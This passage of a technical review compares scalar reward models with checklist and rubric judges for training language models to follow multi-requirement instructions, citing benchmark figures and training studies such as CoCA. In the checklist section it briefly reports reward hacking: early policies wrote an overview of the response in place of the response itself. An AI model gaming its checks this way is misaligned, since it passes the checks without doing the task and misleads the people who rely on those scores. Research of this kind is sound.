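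All 12 general models that judged the responses both with and without the checklist ranked them better with it. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 0.51 to 0.57, and that of GLM-4.6, an open model, rose from 0.27 to 0.42. The best scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 0.13. People using the checklist scored 0.76.

This is good evidence for part of the measurement claim, because the same model measured requirements less well when it judged the whole response. However, the checklist also listed the requirements, so some of the gain may come from the model not having to find them in the instruction. This matters most when the requirements are spread over several turns of a conversation or are in a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). When a system prompt and a user's request conflicted, most overall judges tended to favour the response that obeyed the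 user, although the correct ranking put the system prompt first.

Checklist judging also gives each response a single number, the share of requirements it meets. If the requirements were all marked correctly, that number would always rank a pair correctly, since the response that meets one more requirement would have a higher share. IF-RewardBench therefore tests measurement and leaves out the hard cases for the combination claim, where each response meets a requirement that the other misses.

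The advantage of the checklist disappeared when the task was to pick one response. Wen and colleagues gave the judges eight responses to each of 300 new instructions and recorded the share of requirements met by the response each judge chose. Overall judging led to better choices than the checklist for eight of the 12 models. With GPT-5 mini, the chosen responses met 85.7% of requirements under overall judging and 83.8% with the checklist. The overall judges compared all 28 possible pairs of the eight responses, which may have made up for less accurate individual judgements.

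Checking requirements separately doesn't make the checks reliable either. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 653 requirements from 141 instructions. People had labelled each requirement as met, partly met or missed. In one example, the instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and the response includes "A fox hops near a lone tree."

The responses met 555 of the 653 requirements, so a judge that marked every requirement as met would be right 85.0% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judge, was right 85.8% of the time. GPT-5.2 was right 80.9% of the time with reasoning and 77.5% without. The judges found faults that marking everything as met would miss, but they offset this gain with false alarms and often marked partly met requirements as fully met. They were also inconsistent. Over five runs on the same input, GPT-5.2 with reasoning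 changed its label for 14.7% of requirements.

Wen and colleagues found a similar weakness with their larger set. They measure how well a judge identifies missed requirements by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the judge overlooks faults or reports false ones. People scored 0.74, Gemini 3 Pro 0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B only 0.34. Judges were generally best on numerical and format requirements and worst on those about style or the user's situation. If a weak judge scored the rubric, the clinic would get four separate scores but couldn't reliably tell from them which requirement a summary had missed.

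### Is the single output the cause?

A low score on these benchmarks shows that a reward model overlooks violations, but it does not identify the reason, which could have several causes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) criticises Bradley-Terry models for compressing many qualities into one score, but also for learning surface features that happen to accompany better responses, such as a polite tone, and for scoring without reasoning first.

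To separate these causes, researchers would need to use the same language model and training data to build both a scalar reward model and a judge that assesses each requirement. None of these studies does that. Wen and colleagues' results come closest, because they include reward models and prompted judges of the same size from the same Llama family.

| Test | 8B reward model | 8B judge | 70B reward model | 70B judge |
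|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 64.4% | 33.1% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| IFBench (reward-model test) | 62.8% | 57.7% | 59.9% | 62.4% |
| IF-RewardBench, overall judging (τ) | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.054 |
| IF-RewardBench, checklist judging (τ) | – | 0.089 | – | 0.238 |

At 8 billion parameters, the reward model beat the judge on every test, even when the judge had the checklist. At 70 billion, the two were close on the older benchmarks, and the judge was clearly ahead only when it had the checklist. So replacing a scalar output with a written verdict does little by itself, but giving the judge the requirements and having it check each one separately helps, at least for the larger model.

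The match isn't exact because the reward models had extra training on preference pairs, and the 70B judge is Llama 3.3 while the reward model of that size started from Llama 3.1. Reasoning complicates comparisons with other judges, since a scalar reward model normally can't reason before it produces its score. When Wen and colleagues switched off GLM-4.6's reasoning, its τ with the checklist fell from 0.42 to 0.28, though in overall judging it fell only from 0.27 to 0.25.

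Comparisons that keep the single output and change something else are easier to interpret. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of preference pairs. Starting from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, training on either collection alone gave a score of 31.9% on precise instructions, and training on both gave 44.4%. The starting model also mattered. With both collections, reward models built on the instruction-trained versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B scored 44.4%, against 36.2% for those built on the raw versions. The 70B Llama model scored 41.9%, so size didn't help.

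The largest difference is between two Skywork reward models, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The original scored 42.5% on precise instructions. Version 2, whose developers focused on collecting and curating more preference data, scored 66.3%. A reward model with a single output can therefore avoid the low scores that most of them get.

But the improvement may be narrow. On the IFBench cases, version 2 scored 62.8% in Wen and colleagues' tests, while an earlier 8B Skywork model averaged 64.6% in Peng and colleagues' tests. Better data may have taught version 2 to recognise simple, checkable requirements like those in RewardBench 2 without making it better at handling several requirements combined in one instruction. If so, a single overall score may still be a poor way to learn about requirements in combination, as the dilution argument predicts.

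### Interference inside reward models

Accuracy tests don't examine a reward model's internals, but Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) did so in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 scalar reward models from small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 language models, using the Anthropic dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues also used. They trained a third of the models on helpfulness judgements, a third on harmlessness judgements, and a third on both.

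Tanwar and Atanasova measure "retention", the share of cases the mixed model got right among those that at least one single-goal model got right. Retention averaged 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. They take these low figures as a sign that the two goals interfere.

Retention is a poor measure when models are guessing, because three models that chose at random between two responses would have a retention of 50%. On RewardBench 2's precise instructions, retention was 39%, but the models scored between 22.6% and 26.3%, and guessing gives 25%, so they had learned nothing there that mixed training could destroy. Across the 17 helpfulness tests, the mixed models averaged 50.3% and the helpfulness-only models 51.3%, so mixing lowered the average by only one percentage point.

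The mixed models could do much worse on harmlessness than the harmlessness-only models. On a set of prompts that a model should refuse, the harmlessness-only models were right 89% of the time, and retention was 33%. These figures imply that the mixed models were right at most about 40% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar imbalance.

To find the source of the interference, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10% of neurons that were most active on each kind of data and set their output to zero. Removing the helpfulness neurons lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests. Removing the harmlessness neurons lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. They conclude that each set of neurons often suppresses the other goal.

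A simpler explanation for much of this could be that the changes damaged the models in a way that weakened their preferences. On the helpfulness tests with two responses, nearly every change moved accuracy towards 50%, as any such damage would. The helpfulness-only models' accuracy fell from 87% to 69% on one set of ordinary pairs, and rose from 23% to 35% on a set designed to make the worse response look attractive.

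In a further, more persuasive experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova examined neurons associated with both helpfulness and harmlessness. Nearly half of the neurons associated with one goal were also associated with the other. They copied the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model, and activity from a helpfulness-only model pushed its behaviour in the opposite direction to activity from a harmlessness-only model. The shared neurons therefore seem to carry incompatible information for the two goals.

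This is interference within a scalar reward model, but it occurs between two broad goals rather than between specific requirements such as a word limit and a request for bullet points. It also doesn't show that the single output causes the interference, because Tanwar and Atanasova trained no model with separate outputs for comparison. Paunova's four heads share one language model, so goals could compete for the same neurons in her design too.

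## Training experiments: separate checks against one overall score

A reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses is only indirect evidence of how well it trains a policy. Experiments that train two copies of the same policy, one on separate checks and one on an overall score, give more direct evidence. Most of them also change something else, such as the judge or the data, which can explain part of the difference in results.

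An early example is *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). People marked the faulty passages in a model's answers to questions and labelled each fault by type. Wu and colleagues trained separate reward models for irrelevant or repetitive text, factual errors and missing information. The policy trained on these did better than one trained on overall preferences. However, it also received most of the separate scores partway through the answer, at the end of the passage each applied to. The improvement could therefore support the measurement claim, the credit claim or both.

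### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared the two kinds of score on a much larger scale. They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and had a 72-billion-parameter language model write a checklist for each. They showed this model responses of varying quality from four smaller models and asked it to list the ways a response could fail. The model also gave each checklist item a weight from 0 to 100.

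The same 72B model then rates each response from 0 to 100 on each item 25 times, and the item's score is the average of these ratings. If a program can check the item exactly, the model writes one, and the item's score is instead the midpoint between the average rating and the program's result, which is 0 or 100. The response's total is the weighted average of its item scores. Scoring the responses took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors.

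The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each instruction. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on any one item, and used DPO to train the policy to prefer the response with the higher total. The policy received no item scores or totals, only which response in each pair was better, as it would from a labeler's overall choice. Any benefit therefore had to come from selecting and labelling the pairs better, so the experiment tests the measurement claim.

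For comparison, they labelled the pairs with two of the reward models that Peng and colleagues had tested, Skywork-Reward 27B and ArmoRM. They also used the 72B judge without a checklist, asking it for either one overall rating or separate ratings of four general qualities: instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty.

All figures in the table are percentages. The IFEval score is strict prompt-level accuracy, and the InFoBench score is the share of requirements met. FollowBench adds up to five requirements to an instruction, one at a time, and the table gives the share of instructions for which the policy met every requirement. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval contain ordinary requests, and their scores are how often a judge preferred the policy's response to a reference model's.

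| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge, one overall rating | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge, four general qualities | 69.1 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
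| Judge with checklist and programs | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist gave the best results on the three tests with explicit requirements, and it was the only method that didn't lower any score. On the strict form of IFEval, it gained only 0.1 points, less than one prompt out of 541, so its main advantage there was that it avoided lowering the score as the other methods did. On the loose form, it gained 2.3 points.

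Skywork beat the checklist on both tests of ordinary requests. Its lead on AlpacaEval was 8.6 points, or 4.4 after correcting for response length. With that correction, ArmoRM and the ratings of four qualities also beat the checklist. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for instructions with many explicit requirements, but not for every kind of request.

FollowBench also breaks the results down by type of requirement. Training on Skywork's labels raised the format score from 60.0% to 62.7% but lowered the content score from 60.0% to 52.8%. Training on the checklist's labels raised content to 66.4%. Constraint interference would look like Skywork's result, with format improving at the expense of content. However, content also fell, to 57.6%, in a policy trained only to imitate the 72B model's responses, without any reward. The loss under Skywork may therefore have come from something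 other than its single score.

Skywork is also the better predictor of which response people prefer. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, it chose correctly in 98.1% of reasoning cases and 93.0% of safety cases, compared with 88.5% and 71.4% for the checklist. A scorer can evidently predict overall preferences well without being a good guide to explicit requirements, which is consistent with the measurement claim. But Skywork and the checklist judge are different language models with different training, and the judge is nearly three times as large, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of separate scores.

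### The same judge with and without a checklist

The judge that gave one overall rating is a closer match because it uses the same 72B model, a nearly identical prompt and the same 25 ratings per response. Adding the checklist and its programs improved the policy by 5.0 points on FollowBench, 8.0 on InFoBench and 3.7 on IFEval.

In an example from Viswanathan and colleagues, a user asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a good translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave the translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. Skywork's single score was also higher for the translation, at 25.5 against 0 for the jumble. The separate checks weren't always reliable, since the checklist's program gave both responses 100.

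The programs account for some of the improvement. Without them, the policy's FollowBench score dropped from 75.3% to 73.8%, still 3.5 points above the result with one overall rating.

How the 72B model wrote the checklists mattered more. When it wrote them from the instruction alone, without seeing examples of weak responses, the policy scored 72.8% on FollowBench. About half of the checklist's advantage over the overall rating therefore depended on information about how responses tend to fail. On IFEval, the policy scored 69.5%, three points below its starting score. Its InFoBench score barely changed, at 84.3%, so a checklist written from the instruction alone was enough there.

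Every checklist also included a maximum-weight item for whether the response addressed the request directly and in a suitable tone. Viswanathan and colleagues added it because early policies sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. This reward hacking shows that a policy can satisfy a list of separate checks without doing the task.

The four general qualities worked less well than a checklist, although they were also scored separately. The policy trained on them got worse on IFEval and gained at most 1.2 points on FollowBench. Even that gain is doubtful, because the published scores for the five levels of difficulty average 70.1%, not 72.6%. Paunova's four heads also score general categories, but she reported a much larger gain from them.

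### A list of criteria, but only one score

A checklist gives the judge specific things to look for and makes it score each item separately. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the separate scores are necessary. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on a similar number of science prompts. A stronger language model wrote a rubric for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria.

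GPT-4o mini then judged the responses in one of several ways. In explicit aggregation, it marked each criterion as met or missed, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, avoiding common pitfalls 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. In implicit aggregation, it read the same criteria and importance labels but gave the whole response a single rating from 1 to 10. In a baseline, it rated responses on the same scale without a rubric.

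The single rating with a rubric gave the best results overall. It beat the rating without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by 7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The policies trained on explicit sums also improved on the starting model, but Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weights may be brittle.

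The result counts against the idea that training needs a separate score for every requirement. The judge had to be given the criteria, but it could weigh them itself. Its advantage over fixed sums is compatible with the combination claim, because a judge can treat a dangerous error as decisive even if the response meets six other criteria. However, the judge also gave a single score. The experiment tried only one set of hand-picked weights for the explicit sum, and different weights might have done as well as the judge.

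A smaller experiment shows how much of the benefit came from giving the judge more information. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on another 1,000. The judge gave a single overall rating in every case below.

| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
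| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written with the reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer, without any rubric, produced 7.8 of the 12 points gained. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method scored only 0.3 points higher, though they describe it as significantly better. Differences this small may be noise, since what appears to be the same rubric method scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another. In the second comparison, removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so there is no sign that the labels helped.

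Separate scores also did badly when the criteria were general. In another version of the experiment, the judge scored every response on the same fixed list of criteria, such as whether it was concise or contained correct information. The policy trained on these scores did worse than those trained on rubrics written for each prompt. This agrees with the weak results from the four general qualities in the checklist study.

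GPT-4o mini also judged the HealthBench evaluation, so some of the gains there could reflect biases in its scoring. GPQA avoids this problem because its questions have fixed answers.

Bhattarai and colleagues report larger gains from summing the scores of separate checks, but they did not train a policy on one overall score for comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on questions and rubrics from scientific documents. On held-out questions, the model's share of available rubric points rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on answers. The same judge model scored responses in both training and testing.

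The results on other benchmarks are a better check on whether the model improved. Accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K and from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH, a harder mathematics test. It rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on the main GPQA set and from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA Diamond. GPQA questions have four options, so the original model did no better than guessing.

These figures suggest that training on rubrics can work, but they can't show that it works better than training on an overall rating, which might have produced the same gains with the same judge and source passages. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only once and didn't isolate the effect of each component.

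### One classifier in place of a preference model

Two studies from 2025 come closer to comparing two kinds of learned reward under the same conditions. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) presented a method that trains a classifier to judge one requirement at a time. A later version, *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025; published at ACL 2026), compared policies trained using this classifier with one trained using a Bradley-Terry model.

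Both studies start with 3,000 simple instructions and use a language model to add up to five requirements to each. They then turn each long instruction into a series that adds one requirement at a time. The clinic's instruction would become "Summarise this report for a patient", then the same with a word limit, then with bullet points as well. The policy trains on every version, so it also gets instructions it can already follow completely.

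The series also supplies labels for the classifier without any human annotation. Suppose the clinic adds the requirement of a reassuring tone. The model writes one summary before the addition and one after it. The classifier learns to treat the earlier summary as missing the requirement and the later one as meeting it. For requirement k, the loss is

−log f(oₖ, cₖ) − log( 1 − f(oₖ₋₁, cₖ) ),

where cₖ is the requirement, oₖ is the response written with it, oₖ₋₁ is the response written without it, and f is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a response meets the requirement.

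Some of these labels must be wrong, because the first summary may be reassuring anyway and the second may not be. The errors seem to have done little harm. In a test by Ren and colleagues, the classifier was right 85.3% of the time, compared with 86.1% for one trained on human-written labels.

Programs check the hard requirements and return 0 or 1. The classifier gives a probability for each soft requirement, and the GRPO reward is the average of all these values. If the clinic's 95-word summary fails on length, passes on bullets and the drug's name, and gets 0.9 for tone, its reward is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0.9) / 4, or about 0.73. Averaging makes sense here because probabilities, unlike Bradley-Terry scores, have a fixed scale.

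The table shows the results of training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, with different rewards. The IFEval figures use the benchmark's loose scoring. The CFBench and FollowBench figures measure how often the model followed an instruction completely.

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 61.7% | 36.0% | 41.7% |
| Bradley-Terry model, 7B | 65.6% | 40.0% | 39.4% |
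| Classifier, 7B, with programs | 71.7% | 42.0% | 49.1% |
| QwQ-32B as judge, all or nothing | 69.9% | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| QwQ-32B as judge, averaged over requirements | 72.5% | 46.0% | 51.1% |

The classifier trained a better policy than a Bradley-Terry model of the same size on all three tests. The difference was largest on FollowBench, where the Bradley-Terry reward made the policy slightly worse than before training.

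The program checks could explain much of this lead on IFEval and CFBench. Ren and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry model only briefly, so it isn't clear whether the policy trained on it also received those checks. If it didn't, the fair comparison is with the policy trained on the classifier alone, which they tested in the earlier study. That policy scored 67.5% on IFEval, 40.0% on CFBench and 46.7% on FollowBench. It led the Bradley-Terry policy by 1.9 points on IFEval and 7.3 points on FollowBench, and had no lead on CFBench.

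The classifier also has an easier task because it doesn't have to find the requirements in the instruction. A Bradley-Terry model trained to compare responses on one requirement at a time would have separated the effect of the loss from the effect of decomposition.

A small ranking test points the same way. People ranked responses to 50 instructions with four requirements and 50 with five. Kendall's τ between their rankings and the Bradley-Terry model's was 0.59 with four requirements and 0.49 with five, while the classifier's was 0.63 and 0.61. A decline in the Bradley-Terry model's agreement as requirements are added would fit the dilution argument, but results for only two requirement counts, with 50 instructions each, are weak support for it.

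Other parts of the method mattered about as much as the programs did. When Ren and colleagues trained on the full instructions without the easier versions, the scores fell to 67.7% on IFEval, 40.0% on CFBench and 45.5% on FollowBench. Replacing the classifier's probabilities with yes-or-no answers lowered the score on each test by one to two points.

The two studies don't provide independent evidence, because they use the same dataset and their main results for the distilled 7B model are identical. Some other figures differ without an obvious reason. On CFBench, for example, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 38% in the earlier study and 47% in the later one.

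### Partial credit or all or nothing

If the combination claim is right, all-or-nothing rewards have an advantage over partial credit, because success on one requirement can't offset failure on another.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared separate checks with one overall score at Meta. The paper's benchmark, also called AdvancedIF, contains 1,645 conversations, with prompts and rubrics written by experts. It covers complex instructions in a single turn, requirements carried over from earlier turns, and requirements in a system prompt. He, Li and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick on other prompts, using rubrics written by a model they had trained for that purpose. A separate model, trained on human experts' judgements, checked the responses. The scores below are the percentages of responses that met every criterion.

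| Reward | Single turn | Earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The all-or-nothing reward had the highest average, 4.5 points above partial credit, but partial credit scored 8 points higher on requirements from earlier turns.

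The published average for the mixed reward, 55.7, appears to be wrong and should be 52.8. It matches the single-turn score, which suggests one was copied from the other. If the single-turn score is correct, the mixed reward did worse than partial credit instead of falling between the two.

The partial-credit results are also odd. Training with partial credit reportedly lowered the single-turn score by 11 points and raised the earlier-turns score by 13. This is the only result in the paper, for any model, that is higher on instructions with requirements from earlier turns than on single-turn instructions. If the two scores were swapped by mistake, partial credit would have produced a small gain on single-turn instructions and a small loss on the others. The average would stay the same, but partial credit would no longer lead in any category.

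The test also favours the all-or-nothing reward because it counts only complete success, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A test that measured the share of criteria met might have ranked the rewards differently.

They also suggest that partial credit may be noisier because the model that checks the criteria makes mistakes. It isn't obvious that this favours the all-or-nothing reward. Suppose a rubric has seven criteria and each check is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A perfect response then passes all seven checks only 48% of the time, and a response with one fault passes them all 5% of the time. Under partial credit, the two responses earn 0.90 and 0.79 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The gap between them is about one standard deviation under either reward. Partial credit is about as good at telling these two responses apart, and it can also distinguish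 one fault from three.

Partial credit worked better when Ren and colleagues used QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, as the judge. Policies trained on the average of its judgements over the requirements beat those trained on the all-or-nothing version by 2.6 points on IFEval, 1.0 on CFBench and 5.3 on FollowBench. All three benchmarks count complete success here, so the scoring didn't give partial credit an advantage.

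Ren and colleagues' description of the all-or-nothing version may be wrong, at least for the ranking test. In that test, they report a τ of 0.73 for it on instructions with five requirements. The earlier study gives the same figure for QwQ-32B but describes the judge as checking one requirement at a time. A judge that returned 1 only for complete success would tie four of the five responses to each instruction, and with the usual correction for ties its τ couldn't exceed about 0.63.

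*Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller result for partial credit. The experiment used 402 single-turn prompts from AdvancedIF, with 81 held out, and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The average score on the held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best checkpoint. The same prompts were used to choose that checkpoint, so the gain is probably an overestimate. The experiment had no all-or-nothing version for comparison.

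The strength of the starting policy may explain why the larger studies disagree, since GRPO learns nothing from an all-or-nothing reward when every response in a group fails. In a group of five responses, this happens only 3% of the time if the policy follows the instruction completely in half its attempts, but 59% of the time if it succeeds in 10% of them. Llama 4 Maverick met every criterion on about half of AdvancedIF's prompts before training, so it could probably learn from complete successes alone. The 7B model that Ren and colleagues trained was weaker and had groups of only five responses, so partial credit could help it more.

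## Training experiments: the same criteria, used differently

Other experiments keep the criteria and the judge fixed and change only how training uses the results. The cleanest is by Zhu and colleagues. Their method, CoCA, keeps each response's reward the same and redistributes credit among its tokens.

### How CoCA assigns credit

For each question, the policy writes eight responses, and another language model, gpt-oss-120b, marks every criterion in the question's rubric as met or missed. CoCA splits each response's advantage into one share per criterion, picks the two criteria whose shares are largest in absolute value, and estimates which tokens each of the two concerns.

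To do this, it adds the criterion as a reminder at the end of the user's message and has the policy process the same response again. It then uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the reminder changes the next-token probabilities at each point in the response. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and has a fixed maximum.

Let dₜ be the divergence at token t and T the number of tokens. The token's weight is

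ωₜ = T · e^(β·dₜ) / ( e^(β·d₁) + … + e^(β·d_T) ).

Here β controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the most affected tokens. Zhu and colleagues set it to 5 for medicine and 3 for science. Each token gets the criterion's share multiplied by that token's weight, while the shares of the criteria that CoCA didn't pick are the same for every token.

The clinic's 95-word summary had an advantage of zero, because −0.1875 for length cancelled +0.1875 for everything else. Suppose its three bullets are equally long, and a reminder of the word limit produces a divergence of 0.1 in the first two bullets and 0.4 in the third. With β at 5, the weights are 0.46, 0.46 and 2.07. If these weights apply only to the length term, each token in the first two bullets gets 0.1875 − 0.1875 × 0.46, or about +0.10, and each token in the third gets about −0.20. CoCA therefore makes the third bullet less likely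 and the other two more likely.

GRPO then updates the policy as usual. The extra passes over the responses made each training step only 3.8% longer.

### Results with the same rubrics and judge

Zhu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on about 18,000 medical questions and another on about 18,000 science questions. Both sets came from collections built by Gunjal and colleagues. The baseline used the same questions, rubrics and judge, but gave every token in a response the same advantage, computed from the summed rubric score. Scores are percentages of rubric points, or percentages of questions answered correctly on tests with fixed answers.

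| Test | Before training | Summed rubric reward | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out medical questions | 54.2 | 65.0 | 69.8 |
| HealthBench | 41.9 | 47.5 | 54.3 |
| LLMEval-Med | 51.1 | 55.4 | 61.8 |
| MedQA | 72.0 | 73.8 | 77.6 |
| Held-out science questions | 67.6 | 72.4 | 74.2 |
| ResearchQA | 50.7 | 56.6 | 59.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.7 | 51.6 | 54.4 |
| Average | 55.3 | 60.3 | 64.5 |

The average lead of 4.2 points is much larger than the standard deviation across three training runs, which was at most 0.24. The same judge scored responses in training and testing, so a policy could have learned its quirks. That can't be the whole explanation, because CoCA also led on MedQA and GPQA Diamond, which have fixed answers. When a second judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rescored the same responses, the lead was 3.4 points. With other starting models, the lead was 4.1 points for Qwen3-4B but only 1.3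 for Olmo3-7B.

Zhu and colleagues also followed individual criteria on the held-out questions.

| | Summed reward | CoCA |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: missed criteria that training corrected | 36.7% | 46.3% |
| Medicine: met criteria that training lost | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Science: missed criteria that training corrected | 26.5% | 32.0% |
| Science: met criteria that training lost | 9.5% | 7.6% |

The lost criteria are the closest measure here to a direct count of constraint interference, but training may not have caused all of them. The policy samples its answers, so even an untrained model would meet slightly different criteria on a second attempt. The difference in losses between the two methods is a better measure, at only about two points. If every criterion counted equally, fewer losses would explain about a fifth of CoCA's lead in medicine and two fifths in science. Most of the benefit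 came from correcting more of the missed criteria, so the summed reward's main weakness was that the policy learned less from it, rather than that the policy gave up some criteria to meet others.

CoCA also affected response length and output variety, which complicates the comparison. In medicine, its responses became much longer than the baseline's, and a longer answer has room to meet more criteria. In science, where its average lead was 2.5 points compared with 5.5 in medicine, its responses were shorter than the baseline's in the second half of training. The baseline's outputs lost variety early in training, while CoCA's lost it more gradually. Some of the gain may therefore come from better exploration, which developers can encourage in other ways.

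The theory predicts that sharing one advantage between all tokens makes learning noisier without biasing it. The timing of the gains fits this. On medical validation questions, CoCA took 12 hours of training to pass the baseline's best score, which the baseline took 35 hours to reach. A baseline with more responses per question would have tested the explanation further, since larger groups also reduce noise. But generating and judging responses already takes 86% of CoCA's training time, so larger groups would be a slow way to get the same benefit.

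### What the controls separate

The controls matter more than the headline result. Each keeps the rewards as they are and changes only how the tokens share the credit.

| Token weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| Separate weights for each criterion (CoCA) | 64.5 |
| One shared set of weights | 61.7 |
| Equal weights (summed reward) | 60.3 |
| Shuffled weights | 53.1 |

In the shared version, Zhu and colleagues averaged the weights of the chosen criteria and used the result to spread the response's overall advantage across its tokens. Every token's share has the same sign as the overall advantage, and a response with an advantage of zero contributes nothing. This version gained 1.4 points over equal weights. The version that kept the criteria separate, so that training could reinforce one passage and discourage another in the same response, gained a further 2.8 points.

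This is good evidence for the credit claim. It also supports part of the combination claim, because two thirds of the improvement depended on knowing which criteria the response met, and the sum discards that information. The information helped because training could direct it to particular tokens. Reweighting the criteria without targeting tokens helped less. Zhu and colleagues tried POW3R, which reweights criteria according to how much their results vary within a group, and it averaged 61.1.

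The shuffled version moves each response's weights to random positions, and it scored below the untrained model's 55.3. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that CoCA gives more weight to the right tokens. A random shuffle gives every token an average weight of 1, so before clipping the expected credit is the same as under equal weighting, and shuffling only adds noise. The low score shows how much damage noisy token credit can do. The evidence that CoCA weights the right tokens is its lead over equal weighting.

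Whether weighting by relevance helps seems to depend on how relevance is measured. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the forward KL divergence, which has no upper limit, the average fell to 59.2, below the result for equal weights. When they measured only how the reminder changed the probability of the token the policy had written, the average fell to 54.2.

To check whether the divergence was higher on the words relevant to a criterion, GPT-6 Astra marked those words in 1,000 response-criterion pairs. The average divergence was higher on the marked words in 98.8% of the pairs. It was at least twice as high in only 47% of the medical pairs and 62% of the scientific ones, so the divergence identifies the relevant words only roughly.

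The chosen values of β gave the best average scores in each domain, and if Zhu and colleagues picked them using the test benchmarks, CoCA's reported lead is slightly too large. The lead doesn't depend on careful tuning of the number of criteria, though. Targeting a single criterion per response still gained 4.4 points in medicine and 1.7 in science, and targeting all of them scored at most half a point higher than targeting two.

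### How often do the signs conflict?

Zhu and colleagues argue that the problem is common because signs conflicted in up to 54.6% of medical responses and 50.4% of scientific ones. But these figures are compatible with conflict on only about one criterion in ten, because the rubrics average about 7.5 criteria and a response counts if even one disagrees. If each criterion independently disagreed with the overall advantage 10% of the time, 55% of responses would contain at least one disagreement. A rate of 9% would give the scientific figure. The count also treats a trivial criterion like an essential one, so the share of total credit with the wrong sign would be a more useful measure.

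### From medical answers to instructions

CoCA's experiments concern medical and scientific answers, not formatting instructions. A typical criterion asks for specific content, such as advice on when to seek medical attention, which is usually contained in a sentence or two. In one example from the paper, the divergence is high on those sentences and low on the general care advice around them. But every token counts towards a word limit, and a required bullet format is spread over the whole response. A method that looks for the responsible passage may be less useful for these requirements.

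*Rubrics to Tokens* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to instruction following. It trains a separate model, the discriminator, to estimate how relevant each token is to a given requirement. The discriminator should pick out the tokens that satisfy the requirement if the response meets it, or the tokens that break it if the response doesn't. The policy's update combines these token-level signals with the ordinary advantage for the whole response, so two responses that meet the same share of requirements can produce different updates.

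The paper reports higher accuracy than all its baselines on whole instructions and on individual rubric items. Critics first described constraint interference in this setting, so the result is relevant even though the tasks differ from CoCA's. But the method adds a second trained model with its own relevance labels, so part of any gain could come from the extra supervision. CoCA avoids this by taking its relevance estimates from the policy itself.

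### When one score varies more than another

A developer can also keep one advantage per response but combine the scores differently. GDPO, Liu and colleagues' method, normalises each score within the group before adding them, whereas GRPO adds them and then normalises the total. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, gives the usual reason for normalising first, which is that the score that varies most can otherwise dominate the advantage, even if the developer meant the others to count.

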